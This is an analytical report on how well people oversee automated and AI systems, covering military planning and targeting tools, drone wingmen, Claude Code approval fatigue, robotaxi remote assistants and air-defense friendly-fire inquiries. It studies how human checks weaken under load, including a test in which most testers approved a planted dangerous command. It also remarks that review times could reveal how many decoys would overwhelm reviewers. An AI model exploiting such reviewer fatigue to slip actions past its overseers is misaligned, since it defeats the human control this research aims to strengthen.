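Suppose 97% of a tool's plans really are viable. Out of 1,000 plans, a reviewer who catches 70% of the bad ones and rejects 5% of the good ones would stop 21 bad plans and 48.5 good ones. The review is worthwhile if a bad plan does at least 2.3 times as much harm as the loss of a good one. This is probably true in combat, where a bad plan can lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew. A fast planning tool also reduces the harm of rejecting a good plan, since it can produce another within a minute.

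It is less clear that people whose own plans fail half the time would catch 70% of the machine's errors. Checking a plan can be easier than making one. A planner can quickly see whether a bomber has enough fuel for a proposed route, though finding the route may take much longer. But someone who has forgotten a missile's range will probably miss an error that depends on it. Breaking Defense notes that planning software in other recent Air Force tests made subtle errors, the kind a hurried reviewer is most likely to overlook.

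People can contribute most where they have information that the software lacks. The DASH-3 simulation didn't fully include weather, so the organizers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. An officer who knows that fog has closed an airfield can reject a plan that is valid on all the data in the tool. Checks of fuel and range don't need human judgment, so a second program could do them without taking up anyone's attention.

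One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions", a good foundation but not perfect. Her comment suggests that people improved them. However, the published DASH-3 results compare people with software and include no score for people working with the best tool. That score matters because Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding people tended to make results worse when the AI was better than people at the task.

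Checking also uses up some of the time that the software saves. If a tool takes one minute and an officer needs five to check its plan, the crew has a plan in six minutes instead of the 19 it takes by hand. But if the officer compares ten plans at two minutes each, the total is 21 minutes, longer than planning by hand. According to Soldier Systems Daily's *Army Data Researchers Reshape Soldier-AI Collaboration to Strengthen, Accelerate Battlefield Planning* (2026), Army researchers took an experimental planning aid called COA-GPT to the Army's largest experimental exercise, aiming to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Once planning takes seconds, nearly all the remaining time is spent checking, so even faster software would hardly help.

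### Drone wingmen for fighter pilots

The Air Force has ordered two types of drone wingman, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft: the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that the drones should begin entering service around the end of the decade, and that the Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots, who are already among the service's busiest people, will be the first to direct them from the air.

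How many drones each pilot will direct remains unclear. Proposals have ranged from three to eight per fighter. People in laboratory studies could direct roughly that many, but they sat at a desk and had no aircraft of their own to fly.

Suppose flying and fighting take half of a pilot's time, and total utilization should stay below 70%. That leaves 20% for the drones. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, the pilot can direct two. With eight drones, each would get only seven and a half seconds every five minutes, which might be enough to assign a new goal but hardly enough to examine a target. The larger ratios are therefore plausible only if the drones do most of their work under delegation.

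Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, gave a similar warning at a conference on December 1, 2026. He said that operators were already too mentally overloaded to do everything the service needed, and that connecting all the sensors risked "drowning people in the data". Cropsey wants the pilot's decisions to be largely intuitive, and compared a good interface to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. The comparison is limited because pilots, unlike phone users, face an enemy who tries to deceive them. A simple display helps a pilot act quickly, but it may also hide reasons to doubt a target.

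### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon is also trying to make commands easier to give. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that each drone now needs at least one trained operator to control it remotely for all but the most basic tasks. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, opened a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes software that would turn a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for many kinds of vehicles. In the same release, Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan said that the person must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why".

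The contest has five phases, and The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that the later ones include finding and engaging targets. OpenAI, one of the suppliers, apparently has a narrower role. People familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no authority over targeting (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026).

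On November 19, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the program. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that a Navy SEAL involved in the work said the software would cut operators' workload, but that the Pentagon will not publish results until the contest ends. There is therefore no public evidence yet of how much the software reduces workload or how many vehicles one person can direct with it.

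Plain language should make commands quicker to express, but Olsen and Goodrich suspected that understanding each new situation was the real limit on fan-out. The OFFSET commander's workload score peaked during an attempt to find out what the robots were doing. A spoken order also leaves gaps for the software to fill. "Watch the harbor and stay out of sight" does not specify how many drones to send, how high they should fly or when they should give up. The operator can check the software's interpretation before the drones leave. If each check takes 20 seconds, one order covering 50 drones adds little delay, but checking a separate order for each drone would take almost 17 minutes.

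## Staffing and workload in systems already in use

Military leaders have predicted for more than a decade that machines will take over many soldiers' jobs. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay that questions this hope, cites several such forecasts. In 2014 the US general Robert Cone suggested that robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030, and in 2020 Nick Carter, then head of Britain's armed forces, said a quarter of British troops could be robots within a decade. Systems already in use offer a way to check whether autonomy reduces the number of people needed, though most of the figures come from their makers or operators.

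### The people behind one drone

Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute, argues in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (2024) that autonomy mostly moves people to other jobs. In June 2022 he traveled with a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit that used an autonomous drone. Eight people still had to drive into no-man's-land, set up a communications array and stay there for several hours. They included an operator, a technician, a communications specialist and soldiers to protect them. Others surveyed the enemy's radio signals to help plan the flight, and image analysts studied the pictures.

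Watling expects the same on the ground. A squad of 12 soldiers in three teams might be given a small tracked robot with a machine gun. The robot shoots more accurately than a human gunner but can't storm a trench or climb into a building, so two of the teams have to stay as they are. The third team could let the robot do the shooting, but a soldier would have to supervise it, because Watling has seen such machines keep firing at targets they had already killed and get stuck at a farm gate. That soldier would also need a companion who could help if they were wounded. The robot would therefore make the squad deadlier without necessarily reducing the number of soldiers it needs.

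An army appears to need fewer people per robot when it concentrates its robots in one unit. Watling concedes that two people could oversee the firing of a platoon's worth of antitank robots. But those two have to sleep, so others must relieve them. The robots also need mechanics, software specialists and a vehicle that can tow them out of soft ground.

The Reaper, a large American drone, also seemed to save people at first. A long mission takes three or four crews, each with a pilot and a sensor operator, which is fewer people than crewed aircraft would need for the same coverage. Then the military noticed that the drone could also photograph a much wider area and intercept signals. Making sense of the images and signals took so many analysts and technicians that, by the 2010s, as many as 150 people worked on a single patrol. Automated analysis has since reduced the number, but Watling says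 it is still well above what aerial reconnaissance used to require.

The Reaper example is weaker evidence against savings than it seems. The 150 people produced far more intelligence than the earlier, smaller staffs, and an air force that wanted only the old level of coverage could have kept the savings in staff. Instead, the drone made more work worth doing, as often happens when something becomes cheaper.

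### Operating, overseeing and supporting

People who argue about whether autonomy reduces staffing often confuse three kinds of work. Operating a machine means steering it, aiming its camera or telling it where to go. Overseeing it means checking what it does or proposes to do. Supporting it means maintaining it and using the information it collects (the military calls this use "exploitation").

Operating the systems is only a small part of the work in Watling's examples. Suppose a raid uses five bomber drones, and each needs a pilot and two people on the ground to load, charge and repair it, for a total of 15 people. Software that lets one pilot direct all five drones cuts the number of pilots by 80%, but it cuts the whole team by only 27%, to 11. Further improvements in the software could at most remove the last pilot. The software would still be very useful to a commander who is short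 of trained pilots.

Ukraine's frontline units have 50% to 60% of the people they are supposed to have, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on the use of AI at the front. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* (August 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, that now assigns up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot. The targets can be 35 to 60 kilometers away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction. Route-planning software handles the journey, and the pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike.

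If lining up a strike takes three minutes and the round trip takes 50, five bombers use 15 minutes of the pilot's time in every 53. By the simple fan-out formula, one pilot could handle about 17. The pilot's attention therefore probably doesn't limit the group to five, provided the bombers don't all reach their targets at once. The saving comes from automating the dull part of the flight while a person still directs every attack.

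The same article describes reconnaissance drones that fly themselves to an observation point and back, leaving the pilot to turn the camera. Other tasks have been harder to automate. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, warned that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots takes more people. Robots made by DevDroid drive themselves only across short stretches where the radio link is dead, because cratered dirt roads are so difficult to drive on. Many of the article's claims come from companies that sell the equipment, and it does not give the number of failed raids.

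Flying may also be a smaller part of a drone operator's job than outsiders imagine. Olga Matveieva and Vasil Navumau interviewed 12 operators serving in active combat in Ukraine. The announcement of their seminar, Swedish Defence University's *Human in the Loop?* (2026), describes the work as mostly maintenance, repair and coordination. Operators have to keep adapting a mix of military, commercial and donated equipment to survive jamming, damage and shortages. The system works less well when they are exhausted and becomes reliable again after they rotate out and recover. Twelve people can't represent a whole army, but their accounts fit Watling's and suggest that an operator's workload depends heavily on tasks that laboratory studies leave out.

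Staffing counts also leave out where people work. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and that armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025 while people controlled them from safe locations. Such a robot may need as many people as the soldiers it replaces, but it is still worth having if those people are out of range.

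### Targeting software and smaller staffs

The largest claimed savings come from software that helps with exploitation, the work that took so many people behind the Reaper. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines images and other intelligence on one map. AI marks possible targets, and the software then passes a proposed strike through the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system in exercises to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 people.

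Much of this saving could be real without anyone checking targets less carefully. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the Maven project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analyzing it. If software did all the gathering, 60 people could do the analysis that once took 2,000. A team of 20 would also have to analyze three times as fast or leave some of the work to others. Cukor's percentages come from a remark in an interview, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that most of the time saved was clerical.

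However, the comparison is between an exercise and a war. Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, interviewed people who used, managed or built the system, and did not break down what the 2,000 people did. The smaller cell also relied on software that at least 21 companies helped develop, and its headcount excludes those companies' workers.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the comparison, but it quotes Probasco, so it is not independent evidence. It also estimates that the system now has about 80,000 users, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. As with the Reaper, software that cuts the staff needed for a task may lead the military to do much more of that task.

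Army leaders' next goal is for firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people handled all of them and did nothing else, each decision would get only 72 seconds of one person's time. If two people had to check each decision, each person would have 36 seconds for it.

### Review times and approval rates

According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. That is at least one target every 86 seconds on average. Each approval could have taken longer, because many teams can work at once and may have studied some of the targets for months. CSIS writes that human analysts remain responsible for validating what the AI labels, and that the software can speed up decisions without loss of rigor or judgment. But it doesn't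 report how long reviewers took, how many recommendations they rejected or how many strikes hit the wrong target, so readers can't check whether rigor and judgment were preserved.

In Ukraine, a system called Avengers identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and other cameras. Officials there say that it filters information for people and does not replace their judgment. The Cipher Brief reports that humans still validate the targets, but questions whether exhausted analysts can do this properly. Spending two minutes on each of 12,000 targets would take 400 hours a week, which is full-time work for ten people. At 20 minutes each, the work would take 100 people. An army could assign either number, so the volume alone doesn't show that the checks are a formality. Whether they are depends on how many reviewers there are and what other duties they have, and this information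 is not in the article.

The best-known figure for review time comes from Gaza, in an account that the Israeli military disputes. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and reported in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender marked people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. Officers also said that the system made mistakes in about 10% of cases, but checking the target's sex would catch few of them.

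The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, because analysts could be required to verify each target and still spend only seconds doing so. Interviews with six officers cannot establish how common 20-second checks were, but records of review times could. The Cipher Brief says rubber-stamping has already been observed in Gaza but does not discuss this dispute.

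The article also recommends that armed forces treat approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign. Such rates are a sensible reason to look more closely, but they mean little unless we know how often the machine is right. If 98% of recommendations are correct, perfect reviewers would approve 98% of them, and so might people who approved nearly everything and rejected a few at random. Telling the two groups apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

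Anthropic makes Claude Code, an AI agent that writes programs and, in its original mode, asks permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits. People may look harder at decisions that cover more work, or plans may just need changes more often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To measure this, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic doesn't report how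 many harmless commands it would have blocked in the test. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product, and testers with no real project at risk may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. Even so, the decline within a session is strong evidence that each extra request can make people check the next one less carefully. With fewer interruptions, a developer can also run more agents. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions going at once and checks in when necessary.

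### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis offer the firmest figures on how many people it takes to oversee machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week the fleet provided over 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles.

With 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants, there are about 43 vehicles per assistant, but many of those vehicles are parked or charging. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 are driving at a typical moment, or 17 per assistant. Having 70 assistants on duty around the clock supplies 11,760 hours a week, or 106 seconds for each ride, including time spent waiting for something to do. A taxi driver would spend about half an hour driving the same distance.

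One assistant can cover so many cars partly because nobody watches them continuously. When a car's software can't resolve a situation with confidence, it sends a question that any free assistant with the right training can answer. Answering usually takes seconds, and the assistant then returns to the pool, which works like the shared queue in the mathematical models. However, no remote assistant is watching for mistakes that the car doesn't detect.

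Remote assistants can also make mistakes. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* summarizes the replies. All the companies said their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. However, federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

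In their letters, Aurora (2026) and six other companies did not reveal how often their vehicles request help. Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen materially, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. Those requests may still take up an assistant's attention, but Waymo didn't say how much. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up 6%. This shows that its cars have improved at handling these obstacles, but not whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

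The 70 assistants are also only a relatively small share of the people who support the fleet, according to Waymo, which gives no total. The others include mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security staff. Taxi drivers do some of this work themselves, such as cleaning or refueling their cars. The figures therefore show a very large saving in the labor of operating and overseeing the cars, but not how much total labor is saved.

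Regulation can also set the number of staff. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since loosened. The regulators were concerned about taxi drivers' jobs as well as safety, so the old ratio is a poor guide to how many people the work needed.

The companies also differ in how long they let a person do this job. Aurora's assistants, who support driverless trucks, work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. May Mobility's assistants work shifts of less than eight hours and must take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the letters includes data on how performance changes during a shift.

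### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to already heavy congestion.

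The total work was probably modest. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second check, the checks would have taken 58 hours of work, less than 70 people can do in one hour. Fewer assistants may have been on duty in December than in February, and cars that got stuck surely took longer to help. Still, the day's average load can hardly explain the backlog. Either too many requests must have arrived close together, a pattern that average staffing ratios don't show, or too many must have needed the few people trained to deal with them.

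The delays affected people outside the cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported after a city hearing that at least three Waymo vehicles had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the telephone line for emergency crews trying to get a car moved.

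Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, whose fan-out equation includes waiting times, said the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff.

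Zoox, another taxi company, described one way to manage the risk in its letter to Markey. It tracks how busy its assistants are in real time. When they are overloaded, it brings in more people, transfers work to another center or takes robotaxis out of service. Cutting service limits the fleet to the number of cars the assistants can handle. This works for a taxi company, which can turn customers away, but an army under attack can't withdraw its drones just because the operators are busy. Even for taxis, it helps only if the company acts before the cars are stuck in traffic.

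### Missing comparisons

None of these organizations has run the same operation with and without its machines, so it is easy to mistake the effects of other causes for the effects of autonomy. The US military has fewer active members and many more drones than it did 20 years ago. But *Ghost in the Machine* reports that it also missed its 2023 recruiting goals by 41,000 people, so the smaller force does not show that drones have replaced anyone.

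Comparing people who chose different arrangements has a similar weakness. Anthropic looked at real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks. But users could choose between the two, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, those sessions would look worse even if both kinds of check were equally good. The experiment with planted commands avoids this problem because the testers and the software judged the same commands.

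Other failures are never recorded. SFMTA, which runs San Francisco's streets and public transit, told the state regulator that the city's records could not fully show how driverless cars had affected emergency services during the blackout. A fire crew that finds a way around a stalled taxi may have no reason to report it.

Almost everyone who publishes figures has something to gain from them. Companies want customers and permission to expand, and Markey's office wants stricter rules. Armed forces have a further reason to withhold figures, because an enemy could use review times and staffing levels to work out how many decoys would overwhelm the people checking targets.

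## Investigations of accidents in which operators had little time to decide

Armed forces seldom publish how long operators spend on a decision. But when a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators may reconstruct the decision minute by minute, including what the screens showed and what the crew could have checked. Many of these cases involve air defense crews, who may have only a minute or two to tell an attacker from a friendly or civilian aircraft.

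Air defense crews rely heavily on a system called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). A ship or missile battery sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is harder to interpret, because the target could be an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment.

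### A British Tornado over Kuwait, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator vetoes. The Army psychologist Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a Cold War system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely.

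On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending toward its base, killing both of the aircraft's crew. Shortly before 2:48 a.m. local time, the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight toward them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

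The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British board of inquiry's finding that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew reached headquarters through a neighboring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had also not loaded one of the sets of IFF codes that coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado met those criteria.

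The crew followed their rules of engagement. The Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they had no way to know this, and a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them while they waited.

US Central Command also found that the crew had followed the rules. It attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF failure, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board accepted that the IFF had failed but listed seven other contributory factors, most of which concerned how the Army had programmed, equipped and used Patriot. An inquiry that considers only the equipment failure leaves out the reasons that failure was enough to cause two deaths.

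### A safeguard that fired the missile

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look at each target. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone switched it back to "ready". This added a kind of approval to a system that still engaged targets unless an operator vetoed the engagement.

Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

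The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. This is a mode error, like those Air Force researchers suspected in their drone experiments. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this reasoning hindsight bias and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

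The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain such permission, but no more came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

### Rare errors and even rarer enemies

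The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success. Over 30 days, batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

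US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, a rate that would look excellent in a test. They had only nine real missiles to shoot at, so those two mistakes were 18% of their 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 1%. The Defense Science Board wrote that a largely automatic system with trusting operators suits heavy missile attacks. Almost everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly, so crews there needed to be far more skeptical.

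The Army had reason to expect the problem. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that earlier tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but that operator training did not cover this. The Army's board criticized "rote drills" and "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what their training and the Army's culture encouraged. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that the accidents were predictable. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticized how crews learned to trust the system.

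The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This resembles the takeover problem in the laboratory experiments, except that the crews had to discover for themselves that the automation had failed.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control for the Patriot missile system. But the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had that kind of control on July 3, 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

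Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that also housed military aircraft, while the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's crew radioed warnings to the airliner and got no answer. Seven minutes after takeoff, the ship's missiles hit the plane. The ship's captain had known of it as a possible threat for less than four minutes.

Investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's statements with the ship's recordings. Aegis, the ship's combat system, had tracked the plane climbing steadily and received a civilian IFF code from it. But crew members told the captain that it was descending toward the ship, and one reported an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had not moved the equipment's search area as the airliner flew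 on.

The investigators concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. This differs from automation bias, because a crew member who believed the altitude readings would have told the captain that the plane was climbing.

However, the correct data were hard to use. The displays did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings during a gun battle. Later analysts also pointed out that the computers changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to another aircraft, which was descending far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data for that aircraft instead of the airliner.

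The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was also following the airliner and judged that it was not a threat. The available information was therefore good enough for a less busy crew to reach the right answer. Because Sides was not in a gun battle, the comparison does not prove that the Vincennes crew were unusually careless.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was coordinating air defense for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea when it fired on two of the carrier's jets. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives a timeline from the Navy's investigation, in Greenwich time.

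- **About 5 p.m., December 21:** The carrier's aircraft set out to attack Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected.
- **About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m.:** Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down.
- **Before 11:25 p.m.:** The team on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two that were still flying appeared as "unknown".
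- **11:25 to 11:26 p.m.:** The ship fired a missile at each of the two jets. The crew of one ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.
- **The next few minutes:** Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

The ship's IFF was not working properly. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over and did not know about the fault, though they should still have recognized the jets as friendly from "multiple data points". The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the launches. A radar plane overhead was also having equipment trouble.

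A crew that didn't know about the IFF fault could have greatly overestimated the chance that a silent contact was a missile. Suppose a ship encounters 50 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, and missiles never reply to IFF. If the equipment fails to identify 1% of friendly aircraft, there is on average one silent friendly aircraft for every two missiles, so two out of three silent contacts are missiles. If it fails to identify 20%, there are ten silent friendly aircraft for every missile, and only one silent contact in 11 is a missile.

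Despite these faults, the investigation found that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

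The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group, The War Zone reports. The Navy also found that the IFF problem affected other ships, and it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Equipment faults may therefore have contributed even if the captain was wrong to fire.

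### The Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, 2020

On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that the unit had not realigned its equipment correctly after moving. Directions on the operator's screen were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner that had just left Tehran's main airport seemed to be approaching the city.

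The operator reported the target, but the message did not reach the command center. The operator then fired a missile without the approval the rules required, and fired a second roughly half a minute later. An Iranian commander said soon after the disaster that the operator had had ten seconds to decide. Even if that was true of the first missile, it does not explain why the operator fired the second without approval.

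A Canadian government team also published its findings in 2021. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but it judged Iran's explanation incomplete. It blamed senior officials as well as the people at the launcher. In particular, Iran had left its airspace open to airliners while its air defenses were expecting an American counterattack. Closing the airspace would have prevented the accident without requiring anyone at the launcher to decide better or faster.

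### Whether more time or another kind of oversight would have helped

| Aircraft hit | What the equipment showed | What people did | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A missile symbol, which was wrong | Accepted it | Probably |
| F/A-18 hit by Patriot, 2003 | A missile track, which was false | Gave an order without realizing it would fire a missile | Perhaps, if someone had checked the track and the mode |
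| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Largely correct data | Misread them | Uncertain |
| F/A-18 hit by Gettysburg, 2024 | An "unknown" contact | Assumed that it was hostile | Investigators found there was enough time |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | A wrong direction, after a setup error | Fired without approval | Probably, if the operator had reached the command center |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was the only one that clearly deferred to a machine that was wrong, and the Vincennes crew was the only one that clearly misread a machine that was right. Designers who studied only the Tornado case might tell operators to question the computer more, and the Vincennes case alone might lead them to advise the opposite, but neither lesson works as a general rule.

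More time helps only if better evidence arrives or somebody uses the time to check. The Tornado's flight path was about to change, so even a crew that only waited would probably have received a better classification. On the Vincennes, more altitude readings would have arrived, but the crew had already misinterpreted the earlier ones. Waiting is also dangerous when the threat is real, and the Houthis had been firing missiles at the ships around the Gettysburg.

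Requiring a human to approve each shot, instead of only allowing a veto, would not have been enough either. Both cruiser captains personally decided to fire. In Tehran the rules required a superior's approval, but nothing physically prevented the operator from firing without it. In the Tornado case the crew decided to fire with little evidence beyond the computer's symbol and the missing reply. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

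Several of the more promising remedies would take effect before operators have to make a decision. The British board wanted a narrower definition of an enemy missile, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures save operators' attention by reducing the number of friendly aircraft that look like threats. Corridors can still fail if a crew doesn't know about them or an enemy learns to use them.

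### A count of aircraft accidents

Gawron's 2019 review of automation in aviation covers 26 accidents and incidents. A later analysis of these cases found that 58% involved people who had lost track of the situation or were no longer closely involved in controlling the aircraft. In 36%, people had difficulty directing the automation, and in 27% they were confused about what it was doing. Some cases involved more than one of these problems.

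In 61% of the cases, the same analysis found complicated automation that did not behave as expected or as the situation required. Mode errors, like the one that led to the Patriot launch at the F/A-18, contributed to 38%. Wrong inputs to the automation contributed to only 8%, whereas missing or false signals were central to most of the air defense accidents. Air defense crews have to identify unknown aircraft whose pilots may be trying to deceive them, which airline pilots seldom have to do.

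These percentages describe only accidents already linked to automation, so they don't show how often automation causes accidents or how many it prevents.

### What investigators cannot see

Militaries don't convene a board of inquiry when an operator correctly decides not to fire, so accident records can't show how well operators supervise a machine. Suppose Patriot crews in Iraq saw 100 friendly aircraft that the system had labeled as missiles and fired at two. They would have caught 98% of the machine's mistakes. If they saw only two such labels and fired both times, they would have caught none. The record of accidents would look the same in both cases.

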